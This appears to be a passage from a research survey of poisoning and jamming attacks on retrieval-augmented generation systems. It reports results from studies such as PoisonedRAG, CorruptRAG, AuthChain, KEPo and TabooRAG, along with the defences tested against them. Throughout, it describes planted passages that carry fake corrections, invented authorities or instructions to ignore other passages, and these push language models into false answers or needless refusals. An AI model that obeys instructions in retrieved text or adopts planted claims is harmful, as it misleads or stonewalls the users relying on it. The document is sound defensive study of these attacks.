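Where the attacker puts the vectors therefore makes a large difference. Li and colleagues added vectors amounting to about 1% of the corpus. When placed at the global centroid, these filled about 30% of the places in the top ten. Li and colleagues report in their summary that the vectors filled roughly 80% when spread over the centres of more than 3,000 clusters, but their detailed results support that figure only for HotpotQA. The table gives the share of top-ten places that planted vectors filled in an exact search and, in brackets, the share of queries with at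 least one planted vector in the top ten. BGE and GTE are general-purpose embedding models.

| Collection | Contriever | BGE | GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% (93.4%) | 72.7% (94.4%) | 68.1% (90.4%) |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% (72.6%) | 57.9% (80.3%) | 47.2% (69.9%) |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% (72.1%) | 29.6% (46.2%) | 30.5% (48.1%) |

For MS MARCO, one per cent is about 88,000 vectors, or nearly 30 for each of 3,000 clusters. The vectors around one centre are almost identical, so when one ranks highly the others usually do too, and together they can fill the top ten.

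### Four levels of access

Li and colleagues tested attackers who could see different amounts of data. With a full export of the database, the attacker calculates the cluster centres from the stored vectors, which gave the results in the table. With a partial export, the attacker estimates the centres from a sample. Using a tenth of the vectors achieved about 80% of the full effect on HotpotQA, half on Natural Questions and about a third on MS MARCO.

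At the third level, the attacker knows the embedding model but sees none of the stored vectors. They embed questions from public datasets and plant vectors at the centres of those embeddings. The planted vectors took more than 30% of top-ten places on ten of 14 collections, and 98.3% on one of them. On six collections, this worked better than an attack with access to the full database. Questions resemble each other in form, whatever their subject, and their embeddings lie somewhat apart from those of the documents, much as caption embeddings lie apart from image embeddings. The centre of the questions is therefore a better target than the centre of the documents. On the four collections where the attack had little effect, the questions and documents had nearly the same distribution. One was Quora, where users search for questions similar to their own.

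Attackers at the fourth level have no access to the target system. They plant vectors in a ready-made public dataset and wait for someone to download it. On three such datasets, planted vectors took 71% to 76% of the top-ten results. Every other version of the attack requires write access to the victim's database.

The attack also worked on a much larger corpus. In a collection of 138 million documents, planted vectors took 64.0% of the top-ten places when the attacker used the stored vectors and 81.5% when the attacker used public questions.

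Li and colleagues also poisoned the database behind LongRAG, an existing question-answering system. They scored its answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Poisoning lowered the score from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on 2WikiMQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, three datasets whose questions require several facts. F1 does not measure how often the system repeated the attacker's text. Retrieving more candidates for the reranker improved the answers from the clean database, but the attack still succeeded on more than 80% of questions.

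### How close text can come to a chosen vector

The main objection to the Black-Hole Attack is that many attackers can submit only text, and there may be no text whose embedding lies at the centre of a cluster. An operator can also discard any embeddings that come with a dataset and compute new ones. Li and colleagues accept that this removes the planted vectors, but they think it takes too many resources to do often.

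For questions about a single topic, GASLITE's text achieved most of what ideally placed vectors did. In one demonstration by Ben-Tov and Sharif, a single passage beginning with a fixed message reached the top ten for more than 65% of unseen queries about a concept. They also found that passages rank better the closer they get to the centroid, so text can be useful to an attacker without reaching it.

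The objection is stronger for questions on any subject, where Ben-Tov and Sharif had little success with 100 passages. But 100 passages are about 0.001% of MS MARCO, and Li and colleagues planted nearly 900 times as many vectors. Much of the difference may therefore come from the number of insertions rather than from the limits of text. Adding more passages takes a lot of computation because each one requires a search for the right words. The accelerated HotFlip attack takes 15 minutes per passage, so producing one for each of 3,000 clusters would take a single graphics processor about a month.

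An attacker can get an image closer than a text to a chosen vector, because they can change pixels by tiny amounts but can only replace a token with another token. The photograph in the ImageBind experiment reached 86% of the similarity that a perfectly placed vector would have had. Like text attacks, the image attack depended on the attacker's knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues also made hubs using models other than the target. These hubs ranked first for about 76% of captions when one of those models shared most of its image encoder with the target, and for 0.2% or fewer otherwise.

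### Correcting the scores

Researchers developed several corrections for natural hubs long before these attacks. Nielsen and Hansen rescaled each dimension of the embeddings to follow a normal distribution, set all the lengths to 1 and then used mutual proximity, which counts two texts as close only if each is near the other relative to its distances to other texts. On 20 Newsgroups, the combination cut the skewness of the four ready-made models to about 2 and reduced the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 7% to 9%. It hardly changed the errors on the two collections that already had few hubs. Mutual proximity alone made most counts more equal, but the ten blank texts still had more than 100 appearances each.

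The simplified model suggests why subtracting the average embedding might also stop an attack. The subtraction removes a·m from every vector. This leaves only the topic part of a query, b·u, while the planted vector becomes (1 − a)·m, which is at right angles to the query. The planted vector therefore scores 0, and any passage with a positive c beats it. A vector at the centre of a cluster still has some of that cluster's topic, so the model does not predict how well the subtraction works against it.

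Li and colleagues tried three corrections on Contriever. Z-score normalisation rescales each vector's numbers to a common mean and spread. Centred L2 normalisation subtracts the average embedding and then sets all lengths to 1. The third, noHub, computes new embeddings designed to avoid hubs. Each table cell gives the share of top-ten results that were planted vectors, followed by Recall@10, which measures how well the search still finds the right documents.

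| Correction | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 83.1% / 85.8% | 65.4% / 89.7% | 68.7% / 87.5% |
| Centred L2 normalisation | 1.7% / 58.7% | 12.3% / 76.7% | 10.0% / 66.8% |
| noHub | 0.7% / 5.5% | 13.9% / 11.4% | 47.3% / 10.4% |

Z-score normalisation kept recall high, but the planted vectors took more places than without any correction. The noHub embeddings made the search almost useless. Centring was the best of the three, but its recall was only 59% to 77%, a large loss for an operator who doesn't know whether an attack is under way.

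Zhang and colleagues had better results with querybank normalisation, which changes scores rather than embeddings. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and records which stored items come first for any of them. When one of those items comes first for a user's query with similarity s, the system replaces its score with:

exp(βs) / Σⱼ exp(βpⱼ)

The values pⱼ are the item's similarities to the bank queries it matches best, and β sets the strength of the correction. An item that matches many bank queries has a large denominator and drops in rank. With the correction, a universal hub in the photograph collection ranked first for 0% of captions, down from 85.1%, and in the top ten for 12.2%, down from 99.0%. In the clean collection, the correct photograph ranked first for 49.9% of captions, up from 48.4%.

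This correction takes more computation but doesn't reduce accuracy. The bank has to represent what users will ask, and the system must redo the calculation whenever someone adds an item. Otherwise, a new hub stays uncorrected until the next update. A version that used less computation let universal hubs back into the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

Querybank normalisation also did little against hubs aimed at one concept. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for clusters of related captions. These hubs ranked first for all the captions in their cluster before the correction and for 95.3% after it. For hubs aimed at captions containing a chosen word, the figure fell from 28.6% to 22.9%. Both kinds of hub match few of the typical queries in the bank, so their denominators stay small. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) evaluates a newer correction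 by the skewness of the k-occurrences, which could miss these hubs for a similar reason. A hub that ranks first for every query about one concept, but appears for no other queries, may have an ordinary count over all queries.

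## How does a planted passage change the answer?

A passage in the top k changes the answer only if the generator relies on its claim. Zou and colleagues designed their attack, PoisonedRAG, to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the poisoned passage to rank among the top k passages retrieved for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when that passage is its only context. A real context usually holds other passages, so meeting the generation condition makes success more likely but does not guarantee it.

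### One part for the retriever, one for the generator

The two conditions can conflict. A passage that just copies the question ranks very high but contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text:

P = S ⊕ I

The sign ⊕ means placing one text after the other. I contains the false claim, and S gets the passage retrieved.

A language model writes I, the text meant to produce the attacker's answer, in about 30 words of ordinary prose. A program then gives a model the question with I as the only context. If the model doesn't give the attacker's answer, the program requests a new text. Getting a text that worked took 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the collection.

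In the black-box version, S is the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker uses HotFlip to look for a better S:

S = arg max_{S′} Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Q is the question, f_Q is the model that embeds questions, f_T is the model that embeds passages, and Sim is the dot product or the cosine. The claim, I, stays fixed during the search, which takes about 26 seconds per passage.

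Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts of the black-box attack separately on Natural Questions, with five poisoned passages per question. Copies of the question alone filled all five retrieved places but produced the false answer for only 3% of questions. The claims alone filled 48% of the places and produced the false answer for 69% of questions. Together, the two parts filled 96% of the places and produced it for 97%. On HotpotQA, the claims ranked well enough without the question and produced the false answer every time.

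### Five passages per question

The main experiments used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (5.2 million passages) and MS MARCO. For each question, the attacker planted five passages in the collection, and Contriever then retrieved five passages from it. Eight generators wrote the answers, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. Without an attack, PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

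With the black-box passages, the models gave the false answer to between 88% and 99% of questions. With the white-box passages, the range was 90% to 99%, apart from 74% for one LLaMA-2 model on MS MARCO. Knowing the retriever helped little because passages containing the copied question already took 89% to 100% of the places among the retrieved passages. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimised tokens sometimes made the passage's meaning less clear, and that the copied question made the generator more likely to give the false answer.

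The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, which slightly overstates the effect. When they read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In one answer that had been counted as a success, GPT-4 credited John Williams with the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", a phrase from the poisoned passage, and then named the real composer.

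The attack also worked on more elaborate systems, though less often. It succeeded for 70% to 87% of questions on two RAG designs that assess the relevance of retrieved text, because the poisoned passages were relevant. The black-box attack succeeded for 52% to 72% of questions on an agent that ran its own searches.

Some attacks failed because clean passages remained in the top five, and others because the poisoned text itself contained the correct answer. In one of the latter, the text was a story in which chemists had renamed the acetate ion the sulfate ion, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate".

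### Missing gold passages and outweighed ones

Five planted passages usually displace all the gold passages from the top five results, so the generator receives only the attacker's version. Even when gold passages are retrieved, the generator can still give a false answer if it relies on the poisoned claim instead.

Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. The table gives the success rates for the black-box version of their attack with PaLM 2.

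| Poisoned passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first planted passage achieves about half of the full effect. One reason is that the other retrieved passages often include few gold passages (those that support the correct answer). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five passages for 50 clean Natural Questions queries. Most queries had fewer than three gold passages, and only a few had four. Two or three poisoned passages would therefore outnumber the gold ones for most questions.

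Retrieving more passages (a higher k) has the opposite effect. With five planted passages, the attack's success rate stayed high up to k = 5 and then fell. Even at k = 50, when about a tenth of the context was poisoned, the attack succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

A single success rate mixes the two routes. Let g be the share of questions for which no gold passage is in the context, a the success rate on those questions and b the success rate on the rest:

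success = g·a + (1 − g)·b

The 48% in the table could mean that every context held a gold passage and the model still gave the false claim 48% of the time. It could also mean that 28% of contexts had no gold passage (g), and that the model gave the false claim in 95% of those contexts (a) and 30% of the rest (b). The remedy depends on which is true, because better retrieval would reduce g, whereas b depends on how the generator handles conflicting passages.

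### Passages that explain away the correct answer

Three later attacks plant one passage per question and concentrate on b. Each passage gives the generator a reason to disregard the gold passages.

CorruptRAG, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, plants a passage disguised as a correction. The passage repeats the question, then describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by the latest data. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. In a second version, a language model rewrites the correction as natural prose, so that it may also affect related questions.

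On four GPT models and the same three collections, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 52% to 83% for one black-box PoisonedRAG passage. CorruptRAG's success rate barely changed when k rose from 5 to 30. The passage's wording and order mattered more than k. Moving the copied question from the start of the passage to the end reduced the first version's success rate from 97% to 78%, although the retriever found the passage equally often. This supports the suspicion that the copied question also influences the generator. The same move made almost no difference to PoisonedRAG with five passages, perhaps because so little clean text was left to offset them.

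*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduces AuthChain, which replaces the bare correction with apparent evidence. The passage covers every person, place and relation in the question, so it seems to answer all of it. It also includes a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. With one passage per question, AuthChain succeeded for 74% to 90% of questions on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3-0324.

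The two parts can be compared fairly on HotpotQA, because the retriever found each of them for 99% of questions. Averaged over the six models, the evidence alone succeeded on 73% of questions and the dated endorsement alone on 77%. The complete passage succeeded on 87%, compared with 60% for PoisonedRAG. On the other two collections, the retriever ranked the endorsement alone in the top five for only about two-thirds of questions, so the evidence was also needed for retrieval.

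AuthChain doesn't copy the question, and rephrasing the question changed its success rate by at most six percentage points. Three rounds of related dialogue before the question had a larger effect, lowering the success rate against GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA from 90% to 61%, possibly because the dialogue supported the correct answer. The stated limitations are that the tests covered only factual questions and mainly public sources such as Wikipedia, leaving out reasoning tasks, open-ended questions and private collections with strict checks.

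ToxicRAG turns the correction into a story. The passage first acknowledges the accepted answer, then describes invented events that overturned it, such as the discovery of old contracts, and finally lists several authorities that now endorse the false answer. By default, the attacker asks for up to 220 words and 15 authorities. Varying the number of authorities requested from five to 25 made little difference.

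*ToxicRAG* also compares the single-passage attacks in one setting. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. The last column is the share of MS MARCO questions for which at least one poisoned passage reached the top five.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Retrieved, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 46% | 46% | 43% | 88% |
| CorruptRAG, direct | 57% | 41% | 45% | 83% |
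| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 77% | 57% | 59% | 83% |
| AuthChain | 82% | 67% | 61% | 77% |
| ToxicRAG | 91% | 78% | 62% | 66% |

The ranking of attacks by how often they change the answer once retrieved is almost the reverse of their ranking by how often they are retrieved. On MS MARCO, the ToxicRAG story reached the context least often, but it seems to have changed the answer nearly every time it got there. PoisonedRAG changed the answer about half the time it was retrieved. The retrieval figures are approximate because they include passages written for other questions.

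These results come from very small corpora. The Natural Questions corpus held 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of it was poisoned. Poisoned passages also filled 47% of the top-five places, although only one was meant for each question. The paper lists further limitations: each figure comes from a single run, the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions, and the four generators had only four to eight billion parameters. The model that wrote the ToxicRAG passages also judged whether the attacks had succeeded. ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points across the four generators, and the paper does not claim that the lead is statistically significant.

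Success rates differ between studies by more than that lead. Direct CorruptRAG passages succeeded for at least 84% of questions in the original tests and for 28% to 58% in this comparison, which used different generators, retrievers and corpora. Results can differ even when the set-ups are similar. With GPT-4o, Contriever, MS MARCO and k = 5, one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded for 61% of questions in the CorruptRAG experiments and for 25% in the AuthChain experiments.

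### How models weigh conflicting passages

An experiment in *One Shot Dominance* isolates the second route by always including the correct answer in the context. It uses 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, so the false passages contradicted both the other passages and the model's own knowledge. The plain false passages were real documents with the correct answer replaced, and the endorsed ones added an institution's endorsement and a recent date. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered falsely, first with the plain passages and then with the endorsed ones.

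| Correct share of the documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 37.6% / 71.7% | 41.1% / 55.4% | 17.9% / 55.5% |
| Two-thirds | 14.5% / 52.1% | 16.2% / 40.2% | 7.6% / 43.5% |
| Three-quarters | 7.6% / 47.0% | 16.8% / 42.9% | 2.5% / 46.1% |

Repetition has a strong effect on plain claims. When correct documents outnumbered false ones by three to one, GPT-4o almost never gave the false answer. But the endorsement and date raised GPT-4o's rate of false answers from 2.5% to 46.1%, and increasing the correct share from two-thirds to three-quarters no longer helped either GPT-4 model.

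The plain passages also succeeded less often here than the single PoisonedRAG passage did in an ordinary top five. This may be because many successes in ordinary corpora come from questions with few or no gold passages. It could also be because the questions here were ones the models could already answer.

In a second experiment, the correct documents were in the minority, and some of them were restructured like AuthChain's evidence to cover every element of the question. With three-quarters of the documents false, GPT-4o still answered 79.7% of questions correctly when the correct documents were plain and 88.2% when they were restructured. For GPT-3.5, restructuring raised accuracy from 60.7% to 75.7%. Complete, self-contained text therefore makes models more likely to adopt true claims as well as false ones.

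The two experiments also suggest that true claims survive being outnumbered much better than false ones. GPT-4o's own knowledge probably explains this, but the experiments used different questions, so the figures do not measure how much that knowledge contributes.

The CorruptRAG experiments also test repetition. When Zhang and colleagues added correct passages on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, according to their table (their text gives 1%). CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80% in the direct version and from 95% to 81% in the rewritten one. A passage that calls the correct answer outdated gives the model an explanation for why so many other passages contain it.

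It is less clear how much of this is due to apparent recency. AuthChain adds the date and the endorsement together, so its results don't show how much each contributes. Zhang and colleagues removed "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" and "correct" from their passages one at a time and found little change, but the rest of each passage still presented the false answer as a correction. Testing identical claims with different dates and no named authority would isolate the effect of the date.

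A model that always trusted its own knowledge would resist planted passages, but it would also reject genuine updates, which are a main reason for using RAG. A model that always followed the majority of documents would reject a true correction that first appears in only one. The generator receives only the text, and an attacker can invent an institution or date as easily as cite a real one.

Newer models have not consistently resisted planted passages. GPT-4o resisted the plain false passages better than GPT-3.5 did, but the endorsed ones succeeded about equally often on both when most documents were correct. DeepSeek-V3-0324, from March 2025, gave the false answer to 80–87% of questions under AuthChain. The newest generators in these tests are DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-4B, so the rates may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

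### Instructions instead of claims

HijackRAG, an attack from 2024, combines a copy of the question with an instruction to give a particular answer. It offers no evidence, so its success depends on whether the model follows instructions in retrieved text. *One Shot Dominance* reports that, with one passage per question, the attack succeeded on 47% to 77% of questions with GPT-4 but only 18% to 22% with Llama3-70B, although the retriever found the passage for at least 81% of questions in each collection. A model trained to ignore such instructions could still base its answer on a false claim, because the claim looks like the information it is supposed to use.

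### When the corpus becomes a graph

In the systems described so far, the generator reads the attacker's wording. Graph-based RAG, or GraphRAG, first turns the corpus into a knowledge graph. A language model extracts entities and their relations, such as "Lalo Schifrin – composed – the *Mission: Impossible* theme", and joins them into the graph. The software then divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities and summarises them. For each question, it retrieves the relevant communities and parts of the graph instead of the original passages.

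This step removes much of what makes an ordinary poisoned passage work. A copied question contains no complete relation to extract, and an order to ignore other information contains no useful entities. The false claim may enter the graph, but usually as a small, isolated community that ranks low. *KEPo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested conventional RAG poisoning attacks on medical and story questions and found that their success fell by up to 80% when the system used a graph.

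The KEPo attack connects the false claim to facts already in the graph. The attacker first asks the system the target question and collects the facts in its answer. A language model then invents a dated series of events that leads from those facts to the false claim, along with an earlier background. Because the timeline mentions real entities, the extraction step links the invented events to existing communities. The false claim has the latest date, so the generator tends to treat it as current. An attacker with several target questions can also invent relations between the poisoned texts to join them into a larger community.

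Chen and colleagues justify the timeline with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is after a text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p(Y | X) is the probability that a language model assigns to Y after X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. They argue that a gradual timeline fits the graph better than a sudden contradiction because it is less surprising.

Part of the reduction in perplexity comes from averaging over a longer text. If each token of a bare false claim has a probability of 0.1, the claim's perplexity is 10. If a timeline of equal length, also with a probability of 0.1 per token, precedes the claim and makes it nearly certain, the perplexity of the whole text falls to √10, or about 3.2, although the timeline is as surprising as the bare claim was. If the timeline's tokens have a probability of 0.2 instead, the perplexity falls further, to about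 2.2. The lower perplexity therefore does not establish that the story is easier to believe. The story's links to real entities explain more directly why the graph retrieves it.

Chen and colleagues report that KEPo succeeded more often than the earlier attacks, both on GraphRAG and on ordinary RAG. Building a graph thus blocks passages written for a plain retriever, but it does not check whether the extracted relations are true. It also keeps the generator from seeing the source's wording and layout, which might have made a forged document look suspicious.

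## How can a passage stop a system from answering?

An attacker can hide a fact by making the system decline to answer, without getting it to state a false one. Shafran and colleagues call this jamming in a paper that appeared online in 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or an employee might use it to hide customer complaints from an internal assistant.

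They count a question as jammed if the system answers it from the clean corpus, rightly or wrongly, but stops answering once the blocker document is added. They leave out questions that the system already declined with the clean corpus, which made up between 7 and 51 of every 100, depending on the set-up. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each reply answered the question, and replies containing "I don't know" also counted as refusals. In a manual check of over a hundred replies, GPT-4-Turbo's labels matched human labels at least 90% of the time.

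### Three ways to write a blocker

Like a PoisonedRAG passage, a blocker has two parts. The first is a copy of the question, which put more than 97% of the blockers among the five retrieved passages. No blocker was retrieved for any other question in the tests. The second part pushes the generator to refuse by saying that it lacks information, that answering would be unsafe, or that the answer would be false or misleading.

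Shafran and colleagues compared three ways to produce this part. The simplest is an explicit instruction to ignore the other passages and refuse to answer. Another has a language model write a short text that makes a refusal seem right, for instance by claiming that the relevant details are not public.

Their own method is black-box optimisation, which uses only the system's replies. The program starts with 50 meaningless tokens and picks one position at random. It tries 32 replacement tokens there, putting each version into the corpus and asking the question. It keeps the version whose reply is closest to the intended refusal, as measured by a separate embedding model, then picks another position. A blocker took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 edits and questions. An operator might notice that much activity, and the search works only if the system indexes each edit quickly.

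The tests used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and two embedding models, Contriever and GTR-base. The six generators came from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families and had 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the lowest and highest jamming rates among the generators on Natural Questions with Contriever.

| Reason given for refusing | Instruction | Written by GPT-4-Turbo | Optimised |
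|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | 73–87% | 20–53% | 34–67% |
| Unsafe to answer | 21–82% | 11–33% | 42–73% |
| False or misleading | 22–61% | 8–39% | 35–67% |

Across both collections and both embedding models, the optimised blockers jammed 28% to 73% of questions. Instructions to reply "I don't know" worked best, possibly because the system's own prompt includes an instruction to give that reply when the context is insufficient. Model-written blockers were half as successful on average when Claude 3 Opus wrote them instead of GPT-4-Turbo. Claude sometimes wrote only a harmless description of the subject, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes refused to write a blocker.

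### Why one passage can outweigh four

When the system retrieves five passages (k = 5), a blocker replaces one of the five clean passages, so some refusals might be due to the missing passage. Shafran and colleagues checked this by retrieving only four passages from the clean corpus. Llama-2-7B then stopped answering 10% of the questions, Mistral 5% and Vicuna-7B none. With a blocker optimised to produce the response "I don't know", the figures were 66%, 47% and 39%. The blocker's content therefore caused most of the refusals.

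Using two blockers per question weakened the attack, lowering the rates to 44%, 22% and 21%. Repetition makes false claims more effective, but the program had optimised each blocker separately, and Shafran and colleagues suspect that the blockers interfered with each other. Adding clean passages also weakened the attack. When k rose from 5 to 10, the jamming rate fell from 66% to 51% for Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% for Vicuna-7B.

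One passage can be enough to cause a refusal because it only has to cast doubt on whether the system should answer. Causing a false answer is harder, since the generator has to choose one specific claim over the claims in the other passages.

### Caution as a weakness

A generator trained to decline when the evidence is doubtful may be easier to jam. Suppose a generator answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Four clean passages give it a confidence of 0.8, and adding a blocking passage lowers this to 0.6. The generator still answers if the threshold is 0.5, but declines if it is 0.7. The higher threshold would also stop it from repeating a planted falsehood in which it had a confidence of 0.6, so lowering the threshold to resist jamming would let more false answers through.

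Shafran and colleagues found that existing safety scores do not predict resistance to jamming. They compared three models of 7 billion parameters on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that includes toxicity, privacy and robustness. Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy and the least toxic, yet it was the easiest to jam. Vicuna-7B and Mistral resisted jamming about equally well, although Vicuna-7B scored much higher for robustness on DecodingTrust. Llama-2-7B also ranked first on two other safety benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and ALERT.

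Their explanation is that such scores partly measure reluctance to produce unsafe text, and blockers exploit that reluctance. Three models are too few to establish that safety training causes the weakness, and DecodingTrust had tested a different variant of Mistral. But the comparison does show that a model with a high safety score can still be jammed.

### From old models to newer ones

The optimised blockers rarely worked on a generator other than the one used to make them. When transferred between the six small models, they jammed 0% to 19% of questions. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jammed 0% to 13%. Optimising directly against larger models worked somewhat better, jamming three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o.

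*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) exploits the generator's safety training more directly. Its attack, MutedRAG, plants a passage containing a request for dangerous information and an instruction to respond to that request instead of the user's question. The generator then refuses. With one planted passage per question, the attack blocked 65% to 97% of HotpotQA questions across eight models. GPT-4 declined 79% of the HotpotQA questions, but only about 25% of those in the other two collections.

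Both attacks have since lost much of their effect. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested them on nine mostly newer generators and introduced an attack called TabooRAG. The table shows their results for GPT-5.2. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions for which a planted passage reached the top five, and the second is the share the system declined to answer.

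| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised blocker | 96.3% / 21.5% | 89.5% / 19.5% | 98.5% / 25.2% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% / 5.6% | 81.7% / 2.0% | 100% / 4.6% |
| WDoS | 36.1% / 25.0% | 16.3% / 8.5% | 100% / 87.7% |
| TabooRAG | 82.4% / 76.3% | 70.6% / 68.5% | 100% / 94.5% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always ignored MutedRAG's request, even though the retriever found it. It was more vulnerable to WDoS, an attack from an earlier benchmark that puts an instruction to refuse inside a safety warning about the question's subject. When the retriever found the warning, GPT-5.2 declined to answer more than half the time on every collection. Screening new documents with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that Meta trained to recognise such instructions, reduced WDoS's success against GPT-5.2 to between 0% and 1.3%.

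A TabooRAG passage contains no instructions. It is meant to trigger a refusal by presenting the subject of the question as restricted, for example by describing a fictitious court order that protects someone's identity. Under the same screening, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 was still 68% to 76%. Attackers test the text on their own retriever and generator, so they don't need to query the target system.

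Unlike the optimised blockers, these texts worked well on other generators. When the attacker's test model differed from the target, the texts blocked between 42% and 85% of Natural Questions queries. Texts tested only on Llama-3-8B blocked 83% on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train different models to refuse for similar reasons. As evidence, they show that the models tended to fail on the same questions, and that outcomes for other developers' models predicted whether a given model would decline, with an average AUROC of 0.80.

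Another possible explanation for that pattern is that all the models received the same context, so a question with few gold passages might be easy to block on any of them. Missing gold passages cannot explain all of the attack's success, though, because TabooRAG kept most of it when Li and colleagues put every gold passage into the context. The figures for GPT-5.2 may be less reliable because it also wrote the TabooRAG texts and judged which replies were refusals.

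### One blocker for many questions

Shafran and colleagues list several limits of their attack. The optimised text looks odd, the attacker has to know the question, and each blocker works only for that question and perhaps its paraphrases. They leave open whether one blocker could jam a whole class of questions. TabooRAG avoids the odd-looking text but still needs one document per question.

Suo and colleagues grouped similar questions and used the retriever's parameters to write one passage that would block each group. On HotpotQA, 785 passages blocked 92% of 4,232 questions with GPT-3.5, or about five questions per passage. On Natural Questions, 1,468 passages blocked 55% of 2,995 questions, or 1.1 per passage. On MS MARCO, 2,498 passages blocked 28% of 6,070 questions, or 0.7 per passage. The retriever was Contriever, so other systems may be harder to attack in this way.

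An attacker can also block many questions by using a trigger word. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three attacks designed to block any question containing the trigger, using GPT-4o mini as the generator. AgentPoison blocked at least 99% of questions on four of five collections. BadRAG blocked 0% to 35%, and Phantom blocked none, although the researchers had tried to reproduce both faithfully. They credit AgentPoison's success to the design of its trigger, so the result may not hold for words that users would type anyway. The attacker also needs the retriever's parameters and knowledge of the corpus. None of these attacks blocks arbitrary questions with a single passage.

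### What the defence tests found

Optimised blockers look odd, so perplexity can help detect them. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for clean passages, and perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95. But the perplexity filter in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues did not reduce the success of such blockers at all. Even when perplexity ranks passages well, a filter can fail if its threshold is too lenient. The perplexity of TabooRAG's passages also overlaps with that of clean text.

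Rephrasing the user's question reduced the jamming rate of optimised blockers to between 2% and 16%. It also made the clean system stop answering 5% to 14% of questions and start answering a similar share that it had previously declined. Against TabooRAG on GPT-5.2, rephrasing cut the attack's success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS MARCO but hardly changed the results on the other two collections.

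Shafran and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two kinds of extra training that teach a generator to ignore instructions in retrieved text. StruQ made explicit instructions less effective on two of three models, but it often made optimised blockers more effective. In one case on Mistral, their success rate rose from 35% to 50%. With SecAlign, which also trains the model away from undesired replies, optimised blockers succeeded 5–20% of the time and explicit instructions 0–10%. These tests used only 20 questions, and SecAlign may also cause a model to ignore legitimate instructions.

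Defences that change how the generator uses its passages did better in the benchmark. On Natural Questions, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG cut the success rate of all three kinds of blocker from 59–87% to 0–8%, but they left PoisonedRAG's false answers at 56–58%. The older blockers therefore seem easier to stop than false claims, though the benchmark predates TabooRAG.

### Three ways to lose an answer

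A system may decline to answer because a blocker caused the generator to refuse, because planted passages crowded out the gold ones, or because a filter deleted clean passages along with poisoned ones. The user may see the same "I don't know" in each case, but an operator can tell them apart by recording which passages the retriever returned and which ones reached the generator. If a gold passage reached the generator, the generator refused despite having it. If the retriever returned a gold passage that never reached the generator, the filter removed it. If the corpus holds a gold passage that the retriever did not return, other passages may have crowded it out.

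When gold passages are missing, the generator should decline to answer. Training it to resist blockers would not restore the answer, but adding more gold passages might. Zhang and colleagues found that the top five results for most Natural Questions queries included only one passage with the correct answer. They then added many correct passages worded similarly to the questions. Across five collections, the success rate of explicit instructions fell from 68–100% to 0–3%, and that of optimised blockers fell from 35–80% to 0–3%. The correct passages had crowded most of the blockers out of the top five. Few real corpora contain that many correct passages about one question.

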